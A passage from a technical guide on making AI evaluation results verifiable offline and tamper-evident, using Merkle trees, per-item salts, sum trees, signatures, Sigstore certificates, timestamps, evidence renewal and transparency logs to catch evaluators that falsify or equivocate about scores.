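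Separate signatures also lose their size advantage when they are post-quantum. If a regulator opens 100 items, separate ML-DSA-87 signatures take about 463 kilobytes, while 100 inclusion proofs and one signature take about 49 kilobytes. The same problem affects web browsers. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the signatures accompanying a typical web certificate would grow to 7,260 bytes with ML-DSA-44 and 9,927 bytes with ML-DSA-65. Under their draft, the company that issues certificates signs a tree of them and gives each website an inclusion proof.

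A hash chain suits readers who want the whole record. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compared chains and trees as records of how AI agents hand tasks to one another. Their verifier always checks the full history, so a tree only added another consistency check. They expect a tree to help when someone wants to check one selected entry.

Checking a chain can also reveal more than digests. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain for logging AI training runs in which each link hashes the full log entry. To replay this chain from entry 4,711 to the end, an auditor needs the text of every later entry.

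The signed list is often underrated. For a test with 500 items it takes up only 16 kilobytes, and it is simple enough that little can go wrong. A reader who already has the list only needs to compute one more hash to check each further item. The list is still practical with 10,000 items, but with a million it grows to 32 megabytes, and the tree is clearly better.

### Two errors in building trees

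The first common error is to leave out the prefixes, so that a leaf is H(record) and a node is H(left ‖ right). In the five-item tree, someone could then present the 64-byte string L3 ‖ L4 as a record. Its hash is N34, and the digests N12 and L5 complete a proof that leads to the signed root. The verifier would accept an inner node as a leaf, and the evaluator would appear to have committed to a record it never wrote.

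Software that expects JSON would reject those bytes, but some systems use compact binary records. Suppose each leaf is the hash of a 32-byte random salt and a 32-byte record digest. With almost no extra work, a dishonest evaluator can prepare a second, more flattering version of item 3, compute its leaf hash, and use that hash as the "salt" of the real item 3. Later it can either open the leaf normally or treat the leaf as an inner node and show the flattering version one level down, with a proof one digest longer.

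Bitcoin's tree has no prefixes either. Bitcoin groups payments into blocks and stores a Merkle root of each block's payments in the block's header. A lightweight wallet checks a payment with an inclusion proof instead of downloading the block. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin's Merkle Root Construction* (2019) describes how an attacker could create a valid 64-byte payment whose second half is the digest of a fake payment, and then produce an inclusion proof for the fake one. Because Bitcoin's rules restrict what the 64 bytes may contain, the paper estimates that this would take about 2⁸¹ attempts, plus a much smaller search to fund the payment. It also cites two other analysts, who put the main step at 2⁷² and 2⁶⁰. By comparison, finding a collision in the hash function would take 2¹²⁸ attempts.

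Rootstock's *The design of Bitcoin Merkle trees reduces the security of SPV clients* warns that systems that accept Merkle proofs automatically are bigger targets than ordinary wallets. The most thorough fix it proposes is to give inner nodes and payments different prefixes, but adding these to Bitcoin would break compatibility with older software.

The RFC 9162 prefixes remove the ambiguity, because no input can start with both 0x00 and 0x01. The RFC's checking procedure adds a second safeguard. It takes the number of items as an input and rejects proofs that are the wrong length for the item's position. Bitcoin's block headers don't contain the number of payments, so a lightweight wallet can't make this check. The example result record contains the item count, under the same signature as the root.

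The second error occurs when a level of the tree has an odd number of digests. Bitcoin's software pairs the last digest with a copy of itself, and Voight (2012) showed in *Full Disclosure* that different lists can then have the same root. For example, [a, b, c] has the same root as [a, b, c, c], and [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6] has the same root as [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 6].

An attacker could use this to cut computers off from the Bitcoin network by taking a valid block, repeating some of its payments in a way that kept the root the same, and sending it to a victim. The victim's software stored the block, found the repeated payments and rejected it. When the genuine block arrived with the same identifier, the software treated it as a block it already had and didn't process it, which left the victim stuck. The flaw is listed as CVE-2012-2459. The developers fixed it by rejecting blocks with repeated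 payments before storing them, but they kept the tree as it was, and the source code now includes a warning to designers of new systems not to copy it.

An evaluator that used this padding could inflate its score. The root for 10,000 records would also be the root for a list of 16,384, whose 6,384 extra entries are copies of records from the last 1,808. If the evaluator arranges for those 1,808 answers to be correct, the same root fits both 8,200 out of 10,000 (82%) and 14,584 out of 16,384 (89%).

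RFC 9162 avoids copies by joining a digest without a partner to the tree at a higher level, as with L5 in the five-item tree. Putting the item number in each record also helps, because a copy would then be at a position that doesn't match its number. *PrivaDE* (2025), a scheme for evaluating data that AI developers might buy, goes further and hashes the position into each leaf along with a prefix.

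Both errors are well known but still made. The tree Xu and colleagues describe has no prefixes and duplicates the last node. The duplication is unfortunate because their system prices training data, and the same paper tests its pricing against sellers who pad their data with copies.

Simpler mistakes can be just as damaging. In *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges*, Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji (2022) found that several prominent cryptocurrency exchanges had published tree-based proofs that failed at their purpose. Some used SHA-1 or cut digests to 8 bytes. Others put the wrong data into the tree or didn't make sure that every customer had a unique ID. Evaluators are better off using tested software than writing their own. Those who write their own can compare its output with the test values in Benjamin and colleagues' draft, which cover every tree of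 up to 130 items.

### Salts for the per-item records

An inclusion proof contains digests of other records, and short records are easy to guess from their digests. Suppose the evaluator's per-item records look like this:

```json
{"item":4712,"answer":"C","correct":true}
```

Each item has eight possible records, because there are four possible answers and two possible marks. Anyone who receives the proof for item 4,711 also receives the leaf hash of item 4,712, because the two are siblings in the tree. They can then find the record for item 4,712 by hashing all eight candidates and seeing which one matches.

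The next digest in the proof covers two records, which have 64 possible combinations. The one after that covers four records, with 4,096 combinations, and the next covers eight, with about 17 million. A laptop can try all of these in seconds, so an evaluator who opens one item also reveals the answers and marks of 15 others. If the records contained only a pass or fail mark, the guesser could also solve the next two digests, which cover 16 and 32 records, and recover 63 marks in total.

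Adding the private question to the record helps against strangers, who would have to guess its text as well. It does little against the model's developer if the evaluator tested the model through the developer's interface, because the developer's servers then received all 10,000 questions.

A separate 32-byte salt for each item solves the problem for everyone. The leaf hash then covers the salt as well as the record:

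leaf = H(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ record)

To open item 4,711, the evaluator releases its salt, record and inclusion proof. The proof includes the leaf hash of item 4,712, but without that item's salt nobody can tell which of the eight candidates the hash matches.

The evaluator has to store the salts secretly for as long as anyone might want to check an item. Ten thousand salts take up 320 kilobytes. The evaluator can instead store a single master key and compute each salt from the key and the item number with a keyed hash such as HMAC. Releasing one salt then reveals nothing about the others. A master key is easier to back up, but anyone who steals it can compute all the salts.

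If the salts leak, outsiders can test guesses about the answers, though they still can't change a record without changing the root. If the evaluator loses the salts, the signature and the total remain valid. But nobody can then prove anything about a single item, even with a perfect copy of the log, because the salts are as hard for the evaluator to guess as for anyone else.

A dishonest evaluator can also use this as an excuse, saying that the salt is gone when asked to open an awkward item. A client or regulator can prevent that by having a third party hold a sealed copy of the salts, or by agreeing in advance that an item the evaluator can't open counts as wrong.

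### Checking the total

An inclusion proof shows that an item was in the log when the evaluator signed the root, but it doesn't verify the reported number of correct answers. The evaluator could build an accurate tree with 8,200 correct answers, write 8,900 in the result record and sign both. A reader who checked one item, or even a hundred, would find every proof valid.

The most direct check is for a verifier with all the records and salts to rebuild the tree, compare the root and count the marks. The procedure in RFC 9162 reads the records in order and holds at most 14 digests in memory for a test of this size. But the verifier sees every question. If the questions have to stay private, the evaluator can give the full log to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else has to trust that auditor's count.

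Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar problem. They want to prove how much they owe their customers in total and let each customer check that the total includes their balance. *LPOR* (2026) describes a design in which the exchange publishes every entry in the tree as a coded customer ID, a currency and an amount, so anyone can rebuild the root and add up the amounts.

An evaluator could do the same with marks. Each leaf would be a short public entry with the item number, a salted commitment to the question and answer, and the mark. At roughly 37 bytes per entry, the whole list would take 370 kilobytes. Any reader could confirm the 8,200 without seeing a question, and the evaluator could still open single items later. But everyone would see which items the model got wrong, and a developer that logged the questions could then train its next model on exactly those items. Publishing this list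 is probably the best option for a test that the evaluator will retire anyway.

A sum tree keeps more of this private. Each node carries a running total as well as a hash:

```
total = left total + right total
hash  = H(0x01 ‖ left total ‖ right total ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)
```

Each leaf's total is its item's mark, 1 or 0. If the marks in the five-item tree are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the totals are 2 at N12, 1 at N34, 3 at N1234 and 4 at the root. The proof for item 3 now includes a total with each digest: 1 for L4, 2 for N12 and 1 for L5. The verifier hashes up to the root as before and adds the totals at each step to get 0 + 1 = 1 at N34, 2 + 1 = 3 at N1234 and 3 + 1 = 4 at the root.

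These totals leak information. In the small tree, the reader who opened item 3 knows that the model got all the other items right. In the large tree, the proof for item 4,711 reveals the mark for item 4,712 and the number of correct answers in each larger block. Exchanges have the same problem with balances. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) recommends replacing the visible amounts with commitments that anyone can add up without opening them, and adding proofs that no hidden amount is negative.

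A valid proof in a sum tree covers only the additions on one path, so it doesn't establish the total. Mohamed and Karame (2026) note in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* that an auditor must recheck every customer's proof to be sure of the sum.

Still, a sum tree makes a false total much harder to hide if verifiers mark the opened answers themselves and check that no block claims more correct answers than it has items. If the signed total is 700 too high, the excess must come from wrong marks or wrong additions. A wrong addition makes the check fail for every item below it and can't inflate the total by more than the number of those items. So at least 700 of the 10,000 items would fail when opened, whereas in a plain tree the same false total wouldn't make any item fail. Whether anybody catches the false total in a sum tree depends on how many items people open and who chooses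 them.

This only works if every node hashes both child totals separately. The original sum tree, which the programmer Gregory Maxwell proposed for exchanges, hashed only their sum:

hash = H(left total + right total ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

If a node's hash covers only the sum of its children's totals, the evaluator can give different readers different explanations of that sum. Suppose the model got items 1 and 2 wrong, so the total at N12 should be 0, but the evaluator writes 1. It tells a reader who opens item 1 that item 2 was correct, and a reader who opens item 2 that item 1 was correct. Each reader adds 0 and 1 and gets the right hash. If the hash included both totals separately, the evaluator would have to commit to one pair of numbers, and at least one reader would notice the error.

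An evaluator that used this trick at every level of the tree could sign a score of 9,999 out of 10,000 for a log with 1,800 wrong answers, and every single-item check would pass. Readers would discover the false score only by comparing their proofs with each other.

An exchange wants its debts to look small, so it would cheat in the opposite direction. *Security Analysis of Summa's Proof of Solvency Protocol* shows that the exchange can set each node's total to the larger of the two child totals instead of their sum. If it does this all the way up the tree, the debt reported at the root is only the largest single balance. According to the same analysis, Summa, a software project for proofs of solvency, started with the secure version and later switched to the vulnerable one.

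The most private option is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. The exchange Binance stores balances in an ordinary Merkle tree and adds a zero-knowledge proof that they sum to the stated total. An auditor can check this proof quickly without seeing any balance. Mohamed and Karame cite a reported proving time of about one minute on a 32-core machine for every 700 customers.

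That is a heavy burden for an exchange with millions of customers, but at the same rate a proof for 10,000 test items would take about 14 minutes. Binance's proof also handles several currencies, so a proof that only counts marks could well be faster. Such a proof would show that the committed marks add up to 8,200, but not that the grader had marked the answers correctly.

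## Verifying offline: keys, certificates and timestamps

Suppose that in March 2031 a regulator investigating an accident wants to check the 82% result from the running example, which the evaluator signed on October 2, 2026. The evaluator may have closed by then. The case is confidential, so the regulator works on a machine with no network connection and can use only the files it copied beforehand.

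A verifier can check the signature offline. It is harder to establish that the key belonged to the evaluator, and that the signature was made in 2026 and not by someone who stole the key in 2029.

### Finding out whose key it is

The simplest method is to pin the evaluator's public key, which means getting it in advance through a channel the verifier trusts. An official could visit the evaluator in 2026, copy the 32-byte key and file it. The regulator then relies only on its own files and on the evaluator keeping the private key safe. Few methods are better for a regulator that deals with five evaluators.

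Pinning works badly for strangers such as journalists, because an intruder can replace a key posted next to the result as easily as a digest posted there. Pinning also provides no way to warn people if somebody steals the key or the evaluator replaces it. Newer signing tools have not solved these problems, and Josefsson (2026) argued in a post to a security mailing list that they handle key distribution worse than PGP, the decades-old email encryption system, perhaps because their developers have given up on the problem.

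A certificate lets a verifier rely on a third party to identify a key's owner. A certificate authority checks who the evaluator is, then signs a short file containing the evaluator's name, its public key and a validity period. The authority's own key usually has a certificate from a more senior authority, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the verifier already trusts. The regulator can use one root to check many evaluators' keys, but it has to trust every authority on its list of roots, since any of them could, by mistake or under pressure, certify an impostor's key under the evaluator's name. A short list is therefore safer than the long one that comes with a web browser.

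If a key leaks, the authority can revoke its certificate. The authority then publishes a signed list of revoked certificates or answers queries about individual ones. Authorities may drop a certificate from the list once it has expired, so even a regulator with an internet connection might find no revocation record in 2031 for a certificate that expired in 2028.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids long-lived signing keys. An employee of the evaluator logs in with an account at a provider such as Google or GitHub, and the signing program creates a new key pair in memory. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to the account. The program signs the record, enters the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key. Sigstore's *Security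 model* explains that these short lifetimes are meant to make revocation unnecessary.

This approach is already available for AI models. Sigstore, with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released a tool for signing model files, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends short-lived certificates as the default. The tool also supports bare keys, certificates from an ordinary authority and self-signed certificates, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). A self-signed certificate is only a key with a name its owner chose, so the verifier still has to pin it.

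With Sigstore, the regulator trusts the login provider, Fulcio, whoever supplies the time, and the holders of Sigstore's root keys. The signer's account is often the weakest point. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature shows that the signer logged in with a given identity at a given time, but not that the login was legitimate. In May 2026, as VentureBeat reported, security firms disclosed that attackers had used stolen login tokens to get genuine Sigstore certificates for packages on npm, the main JavaScript software registry. Automated checks accepted them.

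If the evaluator signs through an automated workflow, the certificate names the workflow instead of a person. Anyone who can start that workflow can sign, so PyPI, the main registry for Python software, tells its users to limit who can start it.

The regulator also has to know that `results@evaluator.example` was the evaluator's address in 2026, because somebody else may own the domain by 2031. With Sigstore, the regulator therefore pins a name instead of a key, though a name is easier to find in an old contract.

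### Protecting the private key

An evaluator that keeps a long-lived key should store it in a hardware security module, a device that creates the key internally and signs with it on request. An intruder who takes over the evaluator's server can make the device sign forgeries during the break-in, but can't copy the key to keep signing them afterward.

The evaluator can also split signing authority among several people. It could publish a rule that a result counts only if two of three named officers sign it, and a DSSE envelope can hold all their signatures. Threshold signing instead gives each officer a share of one key, and enough shares together produce a single ordinary signature. Sigstore protects its root with five offline keys, held by people at different organizations, and requires three signatures for any change to its top-level keys. A thief would therefore have to steal three keys,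 and the system still works if two are lost. Collecting several signatures takes longer, but an evaluator that signs a few results a month can easily accept the delay.

### Why the signer's own date is not enough

Suppose somebody copies the evaluator's key in January 2028. The thief writes a record with 6,200 correct answers, sets the `finished` field to October 2, 2026, and signs it. The signature is valid, and nothing in the file distinguishes it from a record the evaluator signed that day.

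Once the theft is known, the regulator has to doubt every record signed with that key, including the genuine 82%. The evaluator can also disown an embarrassing result by claiming that the thief forged it.

A timestamp from an outside party solves most of this. If independent evidence shows that the signature existed in October 2026, somebody who got the key in 2028 can't have made it. The timestamp has to cover the signature itself, as Sigstore's *Timestamps* recommends. A timestamp on the record alone would show only that the text existed in 2026. A thief who found an old draft with such a timestamp could sign it in 2028 and pass it off as a result the evaluator had issued.

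The remaining weakness is the delay between a theft and its discovery. If the evaluator notices the January theft in June and the authority enters June as the revocation date, forgeries that the thief signed and timestamped in April will pass verification. The authority should record the date of the theft instead, if anyone can determine it. For the same reason, a revocation list from the day of signing is weak evidence. A list from a month or two later is stronger because the evaluator has had time to notice and report a theft.

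A timestamp also shows only that a record existed by a certain date, and the evaluator could have written it long before then. The evaluator could even timestamp two records, one reporting 82% and the other 89%, and later produce whichever it prefers. Todd, a Bitcoin developer, gives the same warning about someone who timestamps two conflicting chat logs.

### Timestamp authorities

Timestamps usually come from a timestamp authority, a service that signs digests together with the current time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), also known as RFC 3161, defines the protocol.

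The evaluator's software hashes the signature and sends the digest to the timestamp authority with a random number, so the authority never sees the result. The authority returns a signed token containing the digest, the time, a serial number and the same random number, which shows that the reply is fresh. The evaluator should check the token immediately, because it can't get a replacement with the same time later.

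A timestamp token can state its accuracy, in units as small as a microsecond. If it shows 17:05:20 with an accuracy of one second, the authority created it between 17:05:19 and 17:05:21. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, a verifier can tell which of two tokens came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies.

The authority could lie about the time or lose its key. Adams and colleagues warn that if somebody steals the key, no token signed with it can be trusted, because the thief can backdate new ones. A complete record of the authority's tokens may help tell genuine tokens from backdated ones. The evaluator can also get tokens from two authorities at the start, so that one stolen key doesn't ruin the evidence.

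A timestamping authority that retires its key in a normal shutdown should still revoke the certificate and give the reason. If it omits the reason, verifiers have to reject all its tokens, including those issued before the revocation.

Timestamps matter even more with Sigstore, since the regulator must confirm that the signature was made within a ten-minute window in 2026. Sigstore's original log supplies a time from its own clock, but the log's hash tree doesn't protect that time, so the operator could change it undetected. Version 2 of the log supplies no signed time. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that refuses to sign to the new log unless it also has a timestamp authority, because nobody could verify a file signed without one.

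Sigstore planned to move everyone to version 2, but now says its public service will keep version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future. An evaluator that uses the service should make sure its files include an RFC 3161 token, whichever log it uses.

### OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps, which Todd designed, anchors digests in Bitcoin instead of relying on an authority. The evaluator's software sends a digest to public servers called calendars. Every second, the service combines the digests it has received into a Merkle tree. Within hours, a calendar puts a root covering many such trees into a Bitcoin transaction.

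The finished proof is a list of simple operations, such as "append these bytes" and "apply SHA-256", that lead from the evaluator's digest through the calendar's tree and Bitcoin's tree to a block header. The header includes the time, and the network rejects blocks whose time is far off. In Todd's example, the proof for a file containing "Hello World!" ends at block 358,391, from May 28, 2015.

The flaws in Bitcoin's Merkle tree do little harm to timestamping, because someone who passes off an inner node as a transaction is still showing bytes that existed when the block was created.

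| | Timestamp authority (RFC 3161) | OpenTimestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted parties | The authority, and whoever certified its key | Bitcoin's miners as a group |
| Precision | Often a second or better | Two or three hours, almost certainly within a day |
| Cost | Free from several public servers | Free, since one payment covers any number of digests |
| Waiting time | About a second | A few hours for a complete proof |
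| Needed offline | The token, the authority's certificates and revocation data | The complete proof and Bitcoin's block headers |
| Cryptography | Hash functions and signatures | Hash functions |
| Typical failure | A stolen key discredits every token | The evaluator never completes the proof |

An evaluator can easily end up with an incomplete proof. The program returns a file after about a second, but that file only points to a calendar that will have the rest of the proof later. Once Bitcoin has confirmed the transaction, the evaluator has to run an "upgrade" command to complete the file. Otherwise the regulator's disconnected machine can't finish the check, and by 2031 the calendar may have disappeared.

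Each header takes 80 bytes, so the whole series will come to just under 100 megabytes in 2031. The regulator should copy the headers from a source it trusts or have its software check their proof of work, because anyone can write a false date into a single header.

OpenTimestamps is too imprecise to replace a timestamping authority for Sigstore signatures, because a proof accurate to a few hours can't show that a signature was made within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. It is precise enough for a key with a two-year certificate, unless the signature was made close to the certificate's expiry or to the theft of the key. Dozens of companies use it, according to a talk at the free-software conference SFSCON (2025). Getting both kinds of timestamp costs the evaluator almost nothing, and a single failure is then unlikely to make both unusable.

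### Renewing old evidence

A timestamp authority's token is itself a signature, and the signature algorithm may be broken by 2031. The remedy is to timestamp the old evidence again before that happens. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (RFC 4998; Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) describes how to do this for documents that have to last 30 years or more.

Suppose an authority signed the October 2026 token with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme. In June 2027 the evaluator hashes this token and gets the hash timestamped by an authority that signs with a post-quantum scheme. Someone who breaks ECDSA in 2029 can forge tokens dated 2026, but can't show that the forgeries existed in June 2027. The new token protects the evaluator's own signature in the same way, because the old token contains that signature's digest. Gondrom and colleagues call this timestamp renewal. It is quick because the evaluator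 doesn't have to access the original data.

A timestamp token has to be renewed before its signature algorithm is broken. If attackers could already forge ECDSA signatures in May 2027, they could have forged a token dated 2026 that month and renewed it in June along with everyone else. The announcements of December 2026 make it hard to know what to renew in time, because only a small group knows which algorithms are affected. An evaluator that wants protection right away can anchor its old signatures and tokens with OpenTimestamps, which relies only on hash functions.

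Sigstore users have particular reason to do so. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) notes that most of the system is fixed to ECDSA on a 256-bit curve and to SHA-256. Trail of Bits, a security firm, has added a choice of algorithms to parts of the system and written post-quantum code, but Sigstore has not yet announced its plans for the public service.

A weakening hash function calls for more work. The old token contains only a SHA-256 digest, so if people could find collisions in SHA-256, a second document might match it. Gondrom and colleagues' answer is hash-tree renewal, which hashes the data again with a new function H′:

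new digest = H′(H′(data) ‖ H′(all earlier timestamps))

The evaluator then gets a timestamp for the new digest. Including the earlier timestamps in that digest ties them to the data. A new timestamp on the data alone would show only that the data existed on the day of renewal.

In the running example, "data" has to include all 10,000 per-item records and their salts, because the signed Merkle root commits to them only as long as SHA-256 remains secure. Only someone with the full log can include them all. A regulator that holds just the result record and question 4,711 can renew the evidence only for those two.

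Otherwise, anyone with a copy of the evidence can renew it, without the evaluator's permission or key. An archive can put thousands of results into one tree and renew them all with a single timestamp. Someone has to follow the news about broken algorithms and renew the evidence in time, which is probably a greater obstacle than the software. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, already has functions for both kinds of renewal, documented in *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*.

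### The bundle and the check

The evaluator should gather all this evidence into a verification bundle while it is still easy to get. In the regulator's case, the bundle needs the following.

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Result record, in its exact signed bytes | States the 8,200 correct answers and the Merkle root |
| Signature or signatures | Tie the record to a key |
| Evaluator's certificate, and any between it and the root | Tie the key to a name |
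| Revocation list from a month or two after signing | Shows whether anybody had reported the key stolen by then |
| Timestamp tokens with the authorities' certificates and revocation data, and any complete OpenTimestamps proof | Show that the signature existed in October 2026 |
| Renewal timestamps | Protect the older evidence from newer attacks |
| Receipts from a public log, if the evaluator used one | Show that the log's operator accepted the entry |
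| Record, salt and inclusion proof for question 4,711 | Let the regulator check this item |

Sigstore has a standard bundle format for the signature, certificate, log data and timestamps, and its announcement *Cosign v3 is now available* presents the bundle as a single file for offline verification. The evaluator would have to store the revocation lists, renewals and per-item files alongside the bundle.

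The regulator must get the root certificates, the evaluator's expected name and a list of acceptable algorithms from outside the bundle, because a forger would put false ones in it. With Sigstore, the root certificates are in a "trusted root" file. An evaluator might run a private copy of Sigstore, as some companies do. Petrov (2026), who set one up, found that every verifier needs the matching file and that distributing it by hand is inconvenient. The regulator would have to get that file from the evaluator in person or through some other trusted channel, much like a pinned key.

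Verification software makes it easy to forget to check who signed a record. A program that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept a record signed by anyone with a certificate. Sigstore's library guards against this by requiring programmers to specify the expected signer and the file's digest. The options for skipping either check have "Unsafe" in their names.

In March 2031, assuming the evaluator used an ordinary certificate valid from March 2026 to March 2028, the regulator's software would proceed like this:

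1. It verifies the newest timestamp, from June 2027, using a root that the regulator brought and an algorithm still secure in 2031. The digest in this token must match the October 2026 token.
2. It verifies the October 2026 token by the standards of June 2027. The authority's certificate must have been valid and its algorithm secure at that time. The digest in this token must match the evaluator's signature, which therefore existed by 17:05:21 on October 2, 2026.
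3. It follows the evaluator's certificate up to a trusted root and compares the name with the expected one. The time from step 2 must fall within the certificate's validity period.
4. It looks for the certificate in the stored revocation list. If the certificate is there, the revocation date must be later than the time from step 2.
5. It verifies the signature on the record, using the key in the certificate and the algorithm in the regulator's own settings.
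6. It reads the record, confirms the model and the test-set digest, and divides 8,200 by 10,000.
7. It hashes the salt and record for question 4,711 and follows the 14 digests in the inclusion proof to the signed Merkle root.

Steps 2 to 4 largely follow the procedure in RFC 3161. Ordinary software often gets step 3 wrong by comparing the certificate's expiry date with today's date. In 2031, it would reject an evaluator's certificate that expired in 2028, even though the certificate was valid when the evaluator signed the results.

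The regulator should archive the verification program with the bundle and test both on the disconnected machine as soon as they arrive, because formats change quickly. NVIDIA warns that older versions of Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, can't read bundles from the new log. Some of these versions also write a type of entry that no released version of Sigstore's library can verify.

### What the disconnected machine cannot know

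Suppose the evaluator finds a bug in its grader in March 2027. It lowers the count to 7,900, signs a corrected record and announces that it has withdrawn the first. The bundle from 2026 will still pass all seven steps in 2031, because neither the correction nor the withdrawal changes the file the regulator already had.

The authority might revoke the certificate in 2028, after discovering that a thief had the key as early as September 2026. The regulator wouldn't know this when checking offline, because the revocation list in the bundle dates from late 2026. The regulator also wouldn't know if the evaluator had since retested the model and published a newer version of the result.

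An online check could answer these questions, but it would make the regulator depend on the evaluator again. The evaluator's server could be down or permanently shut off. The evaluator would also see who was checking which result, and it could withdraw an accurate result because a client had complained. A bundle that can be verified without contacting the evaluator avoids these problems, but it may be out of date.

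An expiry date inside the signed record is a partial remedy. With a one-year expiry, the 82% would no longer count as a current result from October 2027 unless the evaluator reissued it. It would still be good evidence of what the evaluator reported in 2026, which may be all that accident investigators need. Short expiry periods keep readers better informed, but they also let an evaluator drop an awkward result by not renewing it.

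Another remedy is a status statement, a short signed and dated note that the evaluator attaches to the bundle. It might say that on March 1, 2031 the result was still in force and version 1 was the latest. The regulator can carry the statement to the disconnected machine on a USB stick. The regulator should decide beforehand how old a statement it will accept, because anyone who passes on the bundle can attach an old favorable statement and leave out a later one that reports the withdrawal. A dated, numbered list covering all the evaluator's results makes it harder to leave out a single withdrawal, much as a revocation list does for certificates.

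Sigstore applies a similar rule to its own root keys. The files that distribute them expire, so software can detect when somebody is withholding updates. On the regulator's machine these files will have expired as well, and the software can't distinguish an attack from the missing network connection. It also judges the age of any file by the machine's clock, which somebody has to set by hand.

If the evaluator closes in 2029 and no other organization takes over the status list, the regulator can never get a status statement more recent than the last one from that year. Even an up-to-date list helps only if everyone receives the same one. An evaluator could send the regulator a list that shows the 82% result as still in force and send a rival company one that shows it as withdrawn, with a valid signature on each.

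## Public logs: detecting two versions of one result

Sending out conflicting status lists is equivocation, which means showing different parties different versions of what should be one record. The evaluator could also equivocate about the result itself by signing two records for the same model and test, one with 8,200 correct answers for the regulator and another with 8,900 for a customer of the developer. Both signatures would verify, and neither reader would have reason to suspect that a second record exists.

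A transparency log lets both of them check the same public list. Entries are added only at the end, and others can detect it if the operator alters the list.

### How a log works

The log is a Merkle tree like the one over the 10,000 per-item records, but its leaves are whole result records from many evaluators, and it keeps growing.

1. The evaluator sends its signed result record to the log's operator, who appends it as the next leaf.
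2. The operator computes the new root and signs it together with the number of entries and the time. This short message, the signed tree head, commits the operator to every entry so far.
3. The operator returns an inclusion proof for the record.
4. Once the log has grown, anyone can ask the operator for a consistency proof. This is a list of digests showing that the later tree still has all the earlier entries, unchanged and in the same order.

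The log helps only if readers refuse any result that arrives without an inclusion proof. If the regulator and the customer both do this, the evaluator has to log the 8,900 record before the customer will accept it, and anyone who reads the log will find two records for the same model and test.

Logging also protects the evaluator. A thief who signs a forged 62% result with the evaluator's key has to log it too, and the evaluator can watch the log for entries under its own name.

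### A consistency proof from three entries to five

Suppose the regulator saved a tree head when the log had three entries, the third of which was the 8,200 record. The log now has five entries, and the fifth is the 8,900 record. With the same labels as in the earlier five-item tree, the two versions look like this:

```
   three entries              five entries

     old root                   new root
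     /     \                    /      \
   N12      L3              N1234       L5
  /   \                    /     \
L1     L2               N12       N34
                       /   \     /   \
                     L1    L2  L3    L4
```

The regulator has both roots. The operator sends it four digests, L3, L4, N12 and L5, and the regulator's software makes two calculations from them. The first must give the old root:

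```
old root = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ L3)
```

The second must give the new one:

```
N34      = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
N1234    = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)
new root = H(0x01 ‖ N1234 ‖ L5)
```

Both calculations use the same digests, N12 and L3, which together cover the first three entries. If the operator had replaced the 8,200 record in the new tree, the new root would depend on a different L3. No single value of L3 would then give both roots unless the operator had found a SHA-256 collision.

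The proof would have been shorter if the regulator had saved a tree head at four entries. Its root would have been N1234, and the operator would have needed to send only L5. For a log with a million entries, a proof contains at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes.

The proof doesn't show what the new entries contain. To find the 8,900 record, the regulator has to download entries 4 and 5, hash them, and check that the hashes match L4 and L5.

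### The first use, for web certificates

Certificate Transparency, the first large deployment of such logs, addresses the problem of certificate authorities certifying an impostor's key. RFC 6962 first specified it in 2013, and RFC 9162 replaced that specification in December 2021. Browsers can reject any certificate that comes without evidence of logging, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

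Laurie and colleagues call the programs that do this search "monitors". A monitor fetches each new tree head, downloads every new entry, and confirms that the entries fit the new root. A monitor for evaluation results would raise an alarm if it found two entries with the same evaluator, model and test-set digest but different counts.

Websites need certificates quickly, so a certificate log may first return a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed maximum delay. An impostor's certificate can therefore be in use for up to twice that delay before anyone can inspect it in the log. An evaluator that publishes a few results a month can wait for the inclusion proof instead.

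Under RFC 9162, a log can't change its hash function or signature algorithm during its life. If either becomes too weak, the operator has to freeze the log and should start another. This rule has mattered more since the announcements of December 2026, and anyone setting up a log for evaluation results now would do well to sign its tree heads with a post-quantum scheme from the first entry.

### When the log's operator equivocates

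The operator could keep two trees, one for the regulator with the 8,200 record as entry 3 and one for the customer with the 8,900 record in its place. Each reader would get valid inclusion proofs. The consistency proofs would also pass if the operator extended the two trees separately and never showed either reader the other's tree. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues say users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

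If the operator signs two tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots, the pair proves the fraud, but bringing the two together is difficult. Readers could exchange tree heads, a technique called gossip, but RFC 9162 doesn't define the details. A-SIT, Austria's center for secure information technology, points out that gossip requires broad participation. An attacker who controls a reader's network can also block the exchange, and the regulator's disconnected machine can't take part.

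transparency.dev, a project that promotes transparency logs, favors witnesses instead. A witness is an independent organization that countersigns tree heads. It stores the last tree head it signed for each log, and when the operator wants a signature on a new one, it has to supply a consistency proof from the old one. The witness checks the proof and signs. The technical specification *tlog cosignature* calls this signature a cosignature. Readers can require cosignatures from a minimum number of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof. The cosignatures travel with the tree head, so the regulator can check them offline.

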